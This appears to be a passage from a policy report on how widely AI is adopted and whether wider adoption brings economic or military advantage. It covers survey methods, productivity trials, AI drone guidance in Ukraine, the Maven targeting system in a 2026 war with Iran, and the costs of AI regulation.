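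Even the broader question probably misses some AI use. European statisticians jog firms' memories by listing eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition, and asking whether they use each one for any purpose. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed used the European pattern and the 7% of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025 to estimate that 34% used it for some purpose, twice the rate the Bureau found with its new question. The estimate is rough because it assumes that American firms divide their uses of AI as European ones do.

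The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that an executive order made it ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new term covers the same everyday tools, not the systems that strategists call superintelligence. The change barely affected the answers. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the survey, puts AI use in healthcare at 24.6% in the last round with the old wording, and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

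The two figures also weight firms differently. The Census Bureau counts every firm once, so a two-person plumbing business counts as much as Walmart. The executives' figure for the United States weights each firm by its number of staff, so it is closer to the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI. The difference is large because America has many small firms, but most of its workers are employed by big ones. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with round rates of AI use, chosen to be near what the Bureau found.

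| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Assumed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50 to 249 | 4.1% | 17.3% | 30% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

Counting each firm once gives an AI adoption rate of 17.7%, almost exactly the rate for small firms, because nearly all firms are small. Weighting the same data by jobs gives 30.5%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the real survey, with 18% of firms using AI, or 32% weighted by employment.

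Bonney's result casts doubt on Allen's view that such differences in sampling and weighting are the main reason the surveys disagree. Weighting raises the Census figure by 14 points, but the gap between that figure and the executives' 78% is 60 points. Most of the rest must come from the questions and from who answers them. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census may think only substantial use counts, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Executives also know more about the whole firm than whoever fills in the Census form, and about one in ten Census respondents say they don't know.

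The Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) examines how well a survey of about 750 respondents can represent six million firms. The sample size is a smaller problem than it seems, because a truly random sample of 750 would be within about four percentage points of the truth. The bigger problem is that the executives who agree to answer are probably not a random sample.

Payment records don't rely on what people say about their AI use, but they cover only a selected group of businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers don't represent all American businesses. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives the exact share as 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's records. Payment data also miss firms whose staff use free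 chatbots, and count firms that pay for licences nobody uses.

The Census figure, now about 25%, is the best measure of how many American businesses use AI. For the share of people who use it at work, the best source is a survey of workers, which found 45% in May 2026. The 78% figure is a reasonable upper limit on how many Americans work somewhere that uses AI at all.

### How deeply people use it

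AI use can be widespread across occupations without being common for most tasks. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), economists at the St. Louis Fed asked nearly 14,000 American workers which of their job's main tasks they did with AI. More than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks had at least half of the people who perform them using it. Privacy and the cost of errors seem to hold some jobs back. Only 17% of medical secretaries used AI, though one common way of scoring jobs by what AI can do predicted 61%. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% used it, about twice the prediction.

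American workers in the executives' study used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, and the executives used it for 1.5. In November 2025 about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but Allen reports that only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

There is little comparable evidence for China. CNNIC found that 76% of users ask generative AI questions and 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides, which sounds similar to use in the West. One figure suggests that Chinese businesses use it heavily. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that Doubao has 382 million monthly users and processes 180 trillion tokens a day. That is about 470,000 tokens a day per monthly user, far more than anyone types or reads, so most of them presumably come from companies' software, AI agents and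 video rather than from chats. But tokens measure computing rather than useful work, and an agent that fails at a task ten times uses more of them than one that succeeds the first time.

### What trials of workers found

The clearest evidence that AI helps people work comes from experiments in which researchers randomly choose who gets the tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs. Those with ChatGPT finished in 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents as a company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. New staff gained the most, and the most experienced gained very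 little.

These results are out of date because the tools were far weaker than today's. Later trials tested harder work. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI sped programmers up instead. Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Neither result is statistically clear, and the range for the original group ran from 38% less time to 9% more. The experiment had become hard to run because some programmers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI. The people who gain most from a tool are probably the least willing to give it up, so METR thought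 it had likely underestimated the speedup.

A trial measures AI's effect on a task rather than a whole job, so a firm gains much less than these figures suggest if its staff use AI for only a few tasks, as in Country A, where people used a strong tool on only 5% of the work.

### What firms report

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four countries how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years. More than 90% said it had made no difference to employment, and 89% said the same of sales per employee. The average productivity gain was 0.29% over the three years. The study depends on executives' judgement, and few of them could tell a gain of that size from an ordinary change in sales. They also answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before this year's jump in AI capabilities. Since then, the Census Bureau's national rate of AI use has risen from about 18% to 25%.

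The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. They predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%, with about two thirds of the cut coming through reduced hiring. American executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%, while American employees thought AI would add 0.5% to employment at their firms. The two employment forecasts can't both be right, and executives have a reason to be hopeful about AI because they have been paying for the tools.

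Other firm surveys are a little more positive. According to the trade publication TechInformed, a March working paper from the Atlanta Fed found gains in output per worker that varied by sector, and predicted that they would strengthen during 2026, especially in finance and highly skilled services. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, firms around St. Louis report that AI lets them produce more with the staff they have.

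### What national statistics show

The most careful attempt to find AI's effects in national figures is *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which compares the United States with Europe. It starts with surveys of workers in seven countries in January and February 2026, which asked AI users how much time AI had saved them in the past week. Counting non-users as saving no time, the reported savings were 2.3% of working hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe.

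A time saving of 2.3% is roughly consistent with the trials. In a 40-hour week, it is a little under an hour per worker. If American workers use AI for 1.8 hours a week, they do in that time what would otherwise take about 2.7 hours, a saving of a third. The writers in Noy and Zhang's trial saved 40%. But people are bad at judging their own time savings, as METR's programmers showed.

Bick and colleagues also used official statistics from 29 European countries to test whether productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, after allowing for differences between countries and between industries. They found almost no link for 2015 to 2019, when AI should have had little effect. For periods ending in 2024, each additional 10 percentage points of AI adoption was associated with 2 to 5 points of extra productivity growth. In the United States, the same increase in adoption was associated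 with 2.9 points of extra growth from 2022 to the third quarter of 2025. They found no clear link between AI adoption and employment in Europe or the United States.

The economists warn that none of this proves AI raised productivity. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs. If every 10 points of adoption really added 2.9 points of productivity growth, AI would have made the country about 12% more productive in three years, five times the time savings that workers report. More likely, industries such as software and finance adopted AI early and were also growing faster for other reasons. AI may have contributed too, but the regression can't separate its effect.

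Building AI adds to national output whether or not anyone gains from using it. Five American technology companies spent $412 billion on capital projects in 2025, about 1.3% of GDP. CSIS notes that without information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of that year. A country trying to catch up could mistake growth from a construction boom for proof that AI works. The effect of adoption will be easier to see when the building slows down.

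### The J-curve

People who expect large gains have an explanation for why the statistics show so little. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that new general-purpose technologies make productivity look worse before it gets better, because firms must spend heavily to reorganise and the statistics don't count the result as output.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each settle 1,000 claims a year. This year ten of them stop settling claims and rebuild the process around AI, so the firm settles 90,000 claims instead of 100,000, and its measured productivity falls by 10%. Next year the ten go back to settling claims, everyone settles 1,200, and measured productivity rises by a third. Both figures are misleading, because this year the firm also created a valuable new way of working, which doesn't appear in any accounts because the firm didn't sell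 it, and part of next year's gain is the return on that investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

Something like this happened with computers. The paper estimates that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would put American productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in American factories that used AI for purposes such as inspection and prediction. In Census data for 2017 and 2021, adopters lost productivity in the short run, older firms most of all, while factories that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time. That last result covers only factories that survived, so it overstates the benefit of AI if AI helped put some of the others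 out of business.

The trouble with the J-curve is that it can excuse any disappointment. A technology that does nothing and a technology at the bottom of its J look much the same in a single year's statistics. They should come apart in a few ways:

- A J-curve needs investment. Firms that retrain staff and redesign jobs should do worse than others at first and then overtake them, while firms that merely buy licences should see little change. If AI has no effect, the reorganisers pay the cost and never get it back.
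- Gains should depend on how long a firm has used AI, whatever the calendar year. Firms that started in 2023 should be ahead of similar firms that started in 2025.
- If AI has no effect, firms should eventually stop paying for it.

The Census Bureau now collects some of the data needed for these tests. In its AI supplement, it asks firms whether they have trained staff, changed workflows or bought new technology because of AI. Linking the answers to the same firms' later sales would be a direct test.

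The executives' answers from last winter suggest that most firms had hardly started using AI. If firms were at the bottom of a J-curve, many should have been reporting losses, but 89% reported no change. Workers were also using AI for under two hours a week, which doesn't look like the middle of a costly reorganisation. It is still unclear how much firms will gain when they use AI more, but the executives gave a forecast that can be checked. If they still report no change at the end of 2028, the J-curve will be a poor explanation for the lack of gains.

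### The missing link

A case for putting adoption first depends on countries gaining on their rivals by using AI more, not only on AI helping the people who use it. Ding explains earlier changes in economic leadership this way, through the use of other technologies, but no study has yet shown it for AI.

*Mind the Gap* comes closest to an answer. Bick and colleagues estimate that wider use of AI by workers has raised American labour productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points relative to the European countries they surveyed. The range is the difference between the 2.3% of hours that Americans report saving and the 1.0% to 1.8% that Europeans report, depending on the country. The estimate therefore relies on people's own reports of the time they saved, and assumes that all of this time turned into output.

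Even at face value, the gain from AI is small compared with the productivity gap that already existed. Between 1995 and 2025, output per hour rose by 88% in the United States and 30% in the euro area. That is about 2.1% a year against 0.9%, so the United States was already pulling ahead by about 1.25 percentage points a year. AI's contribution so far would equal between five months and one year of that divergence. Earlier research attributes much of the older gap to America's faster adoption of computers and software, which supports the idea that adopting technology faster can strengthen an economy, but that gap took decades to open.

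In the same study, differences in occupations, industries, firm sizes and demographics account for 55% of the average gap in adoption between the United States and the other countries. Together with whether employers encourage staff to use AI, they account for nearly all of it. Providing tools also predicted use, but training did not. This raises doubts about advice that governments widen use by teaching AI skills first, though training might still affect how well people use AI.

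American strategists are more concerned with China than with Europe, but none of the productivity studies here covers China. The American lead over China in AI use is also getting shorter. CNNIC's share for China passed 50% in the first half of 2026, little more than a year after the share in the American survey did. If rivals can adopt the same tools a year later, a leader keeps only about a year's worth of extra gains, unless early use makes later use more productive. The J-curve implies that it might, since a firm that has already reorganised can make good use of each new model sooner.

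Testing this would take the same survey in China and the United States over several years, linked to output per hour in the same industries. It would also take a difference in access to AI that was unrelated to how well an industry was already doing. One arose in the spring of 2023, when Italy's data protection regulator caused ChatGPT to go offline there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian programmers with others in Europe. The Italians' output fell by around half for two working days, then recovered as many people found ways round the block. That disruption was far too short to reveal anything about national power. A gap of several years in access to good models, which chip controls or a ban on foreign services might produce, could reveal much more, provided that statisticians on both sides measured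 the same thing.

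## Does wider use of AI bring military advantage?

The economic record is still too short to show whether a country gains on its rivals by using AI more. War provides a different kind of evidence, because armed forces in Ukraine and the Persian Gulf have used AI in combat, and officials and researchers have quantified some of the results.

Figures on military AI can measure output, battlefield effect or the outcome of a war. Output is how much a force does, such as how many targets it processes in a day. Battlefield effect is what this does to the enemy's ability to fight. The outcome is whether a government gets what it fought for. High output doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives the example of Vietnam, where American aircraft flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties in a war the United States lost.

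### Why the inventor may not gain most

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* essay against racing to AGI, set out his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010). According to the theory, a force that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

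When a military technology is expensive, rich countries have an advantage. When using it requires deep reorganisation, the leading force is often at a disadvantage because it has the most invested in the old way of fighting, and a newcomer can benefit. Both factors affect how quickly others catch up, and so how long the first adopter keeps its advantage.

Some innovations require a lot of money but little organisational change, and others the reverse. Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive but require little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change a great deal. According to Chavez's review of the book, Horowitz argues that this is why older groups such as the Provisional IRA never took it up, while al-Qaeda did.

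Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation. The British navy invented them in 1918, when it was the best in the world at using battleships. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes how the navy's commitment to battleships shaped how it used carriers. British officers valued carriers mainly because their aircraft could act as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier was a mobile airfield whose aircraft could attack on their own. That idea transformed naval warfare, and Britain did not gain the most from its own invention.

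Other navies found it very hard to copy American carrier operations, even after the best use of a carrier was obvious, because a crew has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had been trying for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Most countries instead chose to threaten carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, which cost much less than having their own carriers.

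The theory's weak point is how to measure a force's ability to reorganise before it has tried. Critics in H-Diplo, an academic forum, object that Horowitz measured it by the age of terrorist groups, and think size would be better. Horowitz admits that explanations based on an organisation's culture risk being circular. Wei and Solingen raised the same problem about Ding's "skill infrastructure".

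In 2018 Horowitz left open how the theory would apply to AI. If military AI stayed close to commercial AI, he expected it to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between countries. If the most useful systems came from secret military research, or needed more computing than most countries could afford, the first adopters would keep their lead longer.

### Electricity and the slow path to military power

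Unlike an aircraft carrier, which has one main job, AI has many uses. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses electricity as a closer comparison. The paper extends Jeffrey Ding's theory of general-purpose technologies to armed forces. His co-author, Allan Dafoe, directed an AI governance centre at Oxford.

Electricity's military gains came from searchlights, from systems that let a ship aim and fire all its big guns together, and above all from communications. Britain's interception of German radio messages may have been the most important factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War. Many people had instead expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon, and in 1911 a magazine predicted waves of electricity that would flash over hundreds of miles and consume everything in their path.

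These gains came slowly. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about fifteen years to build it into its operations, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radios until 1938, fifty years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves.

Electricity also strengthened armed forces indirectly, through factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. If AI follows this pattern, its use in civilian industry will affect the military balance, including through the small productivity gains that economists are now trying to measure.

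Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Russia was the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to build on this. Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz's suggestion that commercial technology tends to reduce differences in military power, arguing that buying a generator is easy but does not electrify an army.

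Electricity is only one case, and some military AI has spread faster. The Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude to its main targeting software in late 2024 and was using the two together in a war about fifteen months later. But officers already used that software, and adding Claude to it did not threaten anyone's command the way radio did.

### Drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of unmanned systems a year, most of them first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Pilots often lose the connection in the last few hundred metres before the target. Russian jammers block radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres of valuable targets, and hills or buildings can also cut the link.

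AI guidance takes over at this stage. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, selects it on the screen and locks on, typically from about a kilometre away. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it, so the drone keeps going if jamming cuts the link. The start-up ZIR sells a module about the size of a bar of soap, and another company, The Fourth Law, charges about $300 per drone.

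According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, this raises the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units can then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Operators can learn the system in a day or less, while soldiers told Steckler that an ordinary FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

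The figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, not from a trial comparing similar missions with and without guidance. Manufacturers also have an interest in reporting high numbers. The low starting rate is for ordinary pilots. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without AI, so they have less to gain, just as the most experienced customer support agents gained least from an AI assistant.

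How much money guidance saves depends on the pilot's skill. Suppose a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $300. With an ordinary pilot who succeeds 15% of the time, each drone that reaches its target costs about $3,300. Guidance that raises the success rate to 75% lowers that to about $1,070. A skilled pilot who succeeds 40% of the time without guidance already brings it down to $1,250, so guidance saves little money. The main value of guidance is that Ukraine needs fewer skilled pilots.

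A guided drone can reach its target without destroying it. Ukrainian forces expect one to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so it will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is weakest. People still choose the targets, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

AI guidance was also rare in the period these figures describe. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all. At the rates above, that would have raised the total number of arrivals by only about 2%, though the true number of guided drones may have been much higher. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher who studied the programme, estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. If half of all drones had it, about 45 in every 100 would arrive instead of 15. Guidance alone would therefore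 triple arrivals, which is much less than the at least twelvefold increase in killing power that Breaking Defense (2025) calculated. Ukraine probably missed the target, since Steckler wrote in August 2026 that drones flown entirely by pilots still vastly outnumbered semi-autonomous ones.

Cheap drones under human control therefore do much of what people credit to AI in this war. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that Ukraine neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet by spending a few tens of millions of dollars on small explosive boats. He thinks drones have also made the front on land more static, because neither side can gather troops for an attack without the other seeing them. That effect is large, and it may be the most valuable one for a country facing a bigger army. A Ukrainian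 soldier told Steckler, "We only stand thanks to drone pilots."

Any advantage from AI guidance is also temporary if the enemy can copy it. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that both sides had increasingly focused on drones that can interpret camera images since at least mid-2023, and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) found that Russia was also moving step by step towards autonomy. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software because Russian engineers can copy hardware within weeks. Such copying is close to what Horowitz expected from military AI based on commercial parts and open-source code.

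### Maven in the war with Iran

In the American case, AI helps with staff work. Since 2017 the Pentagon's Project Maven has used AI to find objects in drone footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other sources on one map, where AI marks possible targets. An officer checks a target, compares the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could hit it, and orders the strike from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said analysts had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

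AI lets military staff process far more targets. According to an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works on Maven, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before AI image analysis and 1,000 with it. The official said adding Claude to the software raised that to 5,000. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The daily figures come from a single source, and an exercise has no real enemy, but even if the true gain is several times smaller, it is still large.

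The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

But 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, roughly a fifteenth of what staff could supposedly process. After the first day, aircraft, munitions, human review and the number of sites worth bombing were more likely limits on the campaign than the supply of targets. If so, raising capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day did little to increase the total number of strikes. It could still have helped in other ways, such as letting staff find a mobile missile launcher before it moved.

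There is little evidence of AI's effect on the battlefield, and most of it comes from the people who ran the campaign. Commanders say that rapid targeting let them disable Iranian forces and keep them from recovering. *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, in Breaking Defense, reports that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran when asked what all the activity on Maven had produced. The Pentagon did say that peak daily use of generative AI in the system had risen by 4,425%, but that figure only measures how much people used the software. Strike counts also don't show whether the strikes hit the right places, and one on the first day killed more than 170 people at a school in Minab.

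The outcome is disputed. In June, Iran and the US announced an agreement to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, leaving the fate of Iran's nuclear programme to further talks (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, 2026). Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, while Washington waived sanctions and let Iran sell oil freely, which AP called a major concession (*US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister claimed "great victories" (Arab News, *Iranian officials portray peace deal as strategic victory over US and Israel*, 2026).

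Steckler concludes that AI made American strikes much faster and more numerous, but that this neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. The claim about strategic success is a judgement about a war whose aims people still dispute. It also does not show that Maven failed, since nobody knows how the war would have gone without it. It is safer to conclude that finding targets faster helps only to the extent that a shortage of targets was the problem, and that no number of targets could settle what Iran would accept in negotiations.

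### What holds the American armed forces back

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a case study of why the American armed forces adopt AI slowly. He interviewed people in the Pentagon, the defence industry and Ukraine, and sorted the barriers into eight groups. Two of these, testing and human oversight, are more useful than the rest because they partly protect soldiers and civilians, and he wants to modernise them rather than remove them.

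Some barriers are technical. Drones have limited battery and computing power, so the best object-detection models that run on such small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Enemies also try to deceive these models. American Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

Military culture is harder to fix with money. In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired Apache helicopters with drones, and a commander said this raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army drew the wrong lesson and from 2014 paired Apaches with the ageing Shadow drone, which took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. But the Army rewarded officers for persistence, gave junior leaders few ways to object, and kept the programme until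 2025. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the idea. The case fits Horowitz's theory well, because the Army treated the drone as an aid to helicopter pilots, much as British admirals had treated the carrier as an aid to battleships.

Bureaucracy hampered the Pentagon's Replicator Initiative, which was meant to avoid it. The initiative launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline in August 2025. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

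Politics can keep old equipment in service. The Air Force has wanted to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone for over a decade and spend the money on one that could better survive electronic warfare, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it from doing so.

The industrial barriers may be the most serious in a long war. Chinese companies supply 90% of the American commercial drone market. American weapons are not allowed to use Chinese components, and one manufacturer said that building drones without them costs a hundred times more. Comparable workers also earn about ten times as much in the United States as in Ukraine. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, has been an encouraging exception. It won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and American forces were flying it in combat within a year.

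Even when drones work and arrive on time, units need guidance on how to use them. Replicator delivered its drones without new doctrine, so units lacked that guidance. In 2024 the captain of an American warship, facing attacks from Yemen's Houthi forces, put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

Steckler thinks a war with a rival as strong as China would remove some of these barriers quickly. Political resistance would be among the first to fade. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, the US government set up a War Production Board with power to redirect industry. Bureaucratic procedures would also speed up. Military culture would take longer to change, as it did in Ukraine, where senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones. More money and better engineers would help with the technical problems, though perhaps not the hardest ones.

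A government still couldn't quickly create a supply of the batteries, rare earth minerals and basic chips that its own industry doesn't produce, and large units would still need time to learn a new way of fighting. Steckler points to Ukraine's F-16 fighters. The United States agreed to send them in May 2023, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. He concludes that what a force has built and trained with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise.

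Steckler acknowledges that drones are among the hardest kinds of AI to adopt, so his study probably understates how quickly the American armed forces adopt AI in general. Horowitz predicted in 2018 that Maven would be easier to adopt than autonomous aircraft, because software that sorts drone footage does not threaten the status of fighter pilots. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) report in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that a related programme to connect sensors and commanders across the services had a basic working version in eighteen months and reached global use six months later. Radha Plumb formerly ran the office behind the programme, though, and in April 2025 Congress's watchdog found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding that work or tracking its progress towards goals.

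### China's armed forces

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat figures comparable to those from Ukraine and Iran. Public evidence is mostly about what Beijing intends and what its industry can make. In March 2026 American intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor in this field". The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing is deploying autonomous drones quickly and building swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another, into military doctrine. The armed forces are also using DeepSeek to help modernise military healthcare. Steckler cites reports that Chinese soldiers train for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms.

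China's clearest advantage is industrial. Its companies supply over 80% of the world's drones, and Ukraine still relies on Chinese parts after years of trying to replace them. Under Ding and Dafoe's theory, this advantage should matter a lot, but how much depends on which industry is most important. China has the stronger industrial base for building millions of drones, but the United States has the stronger one for software like Maven, which needs frontier models and a lot of computing power.

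The Cipher Brief goes further and writes that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States would first have to pass a law. But the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and Plumb and Horowitz still found it stuck in experiments, so access to companies was not what held it back. China's officers would also have to change how they train and fight, and outsiders know little about how well they do this. Horowitz notes that armed forces often imitate more powerful ones even when it is not in their interest. China's long effort to master aircraft carriers suggests that its officers may be as attached to prestigious equipment as American officers are.

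### The best model or the fastest-adapting force?

Plumb and Horowitz think adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese armed forces win the AI race. Scharre calls the race an "adoption competition" and says working out the best way to use a technology matters more than having it first or even having the best version. His estimate that AI takes up only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget gives his view some support.

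The strongest argument that wider use of AI brings military advantage is that armed forces take years to absorb AI, while the American lead in models is a matter of months, as The Cipher Brief points out. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, but American forces take 30 months to put a new model to use and Chinese forces take 20. Chinese troops would then be using a model of the same quality 27 months after the American one came out, three months before American troops.

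Evidence from Ukraine also supports this view. Engineers there train small models on small datasets so that they can run the models on cheap chips and update them as the enemy changes tactics. A frontier model would not fit on a drone with such a chip, though it might help the engineers write the software.

Maven is better evidence that a lead in frontier models can bring military advantage. Once staff had one system for finding and striking targets, the Pentagon could improve it by adding a stronger model, which by the official's figures multiplied output by five. A force that has already reorganised might put each new model to use within months, early enough to benefit from a lead before rivals caught up. But fitting another company's model into classified networks takes a lot of work, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said after the department fell out with Anthropic.

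Cyberwarfare is probably where the best model matters most. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there, because attacks on computers do not depend on moving troops, fuel or batteries. A small team with the best model could find flaws that nobody else knows about, so a lead at the frontier helps the attacker at once. The defender depends more on wide and fast adoption, because repairs take the most time.

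Horowitz's own theory is also compatible with the superintelligence-first strategy. He argues that nuclear weapons, even crude ones, gave great power to the few countries that could afford them, without much reorganisation. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence assume, in effect, that it will resemble the bomb more than the aircraft carrier. The AI used in the fighting in Ukraine and Iran needed pilots, trained staff, aircraft and factories, so the country that organised these best had the most to gain from it. If a future system could do much of that organising itself, how well a country's officers adapt would matter far less.

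## Do guardrails slow or speed civilian adoption?

An army can order its units to use an AI system, but civilian adoption depends on many separate buyers, such as hospitals, banks and bakeries, deciding that AI is worth the trouble. A law can discourage them by making AI slower and more expensive to buy, or encourage them by making them more confident about what they are getting. Most of the rules in dispute here are use guardrails, such as a test that a hiring tool must pass before employers may use it.

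The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) attributes slow adoption partly to too much regulation and partly to too little. It lists "a complex regulatory landscape" alongside distrust and a lack of clear standards, but does not rank the three or estimate how much each matters. The plan tells agencies to find and remove federal rules that hinder AI, and to consider giving less AI funding to states with burdensome rules. It also calls for national standards and accepts that states may pass "prudent laws".

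### The case for fewer rules

Rules can slow adoption simply by delaying a product's release. In 2023 Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to delay releasing its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators finished a security assessment. The law professor Gilad Abiri gives this example in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to show that Chinese AI is not the unregulated competitor that American critics of rules describe. The example also supports those critics, since the assessment delayed public access to the product.

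Complying with a rule also costs money, and a fixed cost is hardest on small firms. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission expects these duties to cost between €23,850 and €40,400 per system, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). For a company that saves €1 million a year by screening applicants with AI, the higher figure is about two weeks' savings. A firm that saves €20,000 a year would need about two years to recover it. But if the supplier pays once and sells the system to 1,000 firms, the cost is about €40 per firm.

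American firms also face costs because each state can regulate AI separately. Suppose a retailer uses one AI tool to hire staff in several states. If one state requires a yearly outside audit and another requires thirty days' notice to applicants, the retailer can do both everywhere with a single process. But it needs two processes if one state requires it to keep applicants' data for years, to prove that it did not discriminate, and another requires it to delete the data quickly. Castro complains in *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?* that states keep adding complexity while Congress is deadlocked on a privacy law. He writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation.

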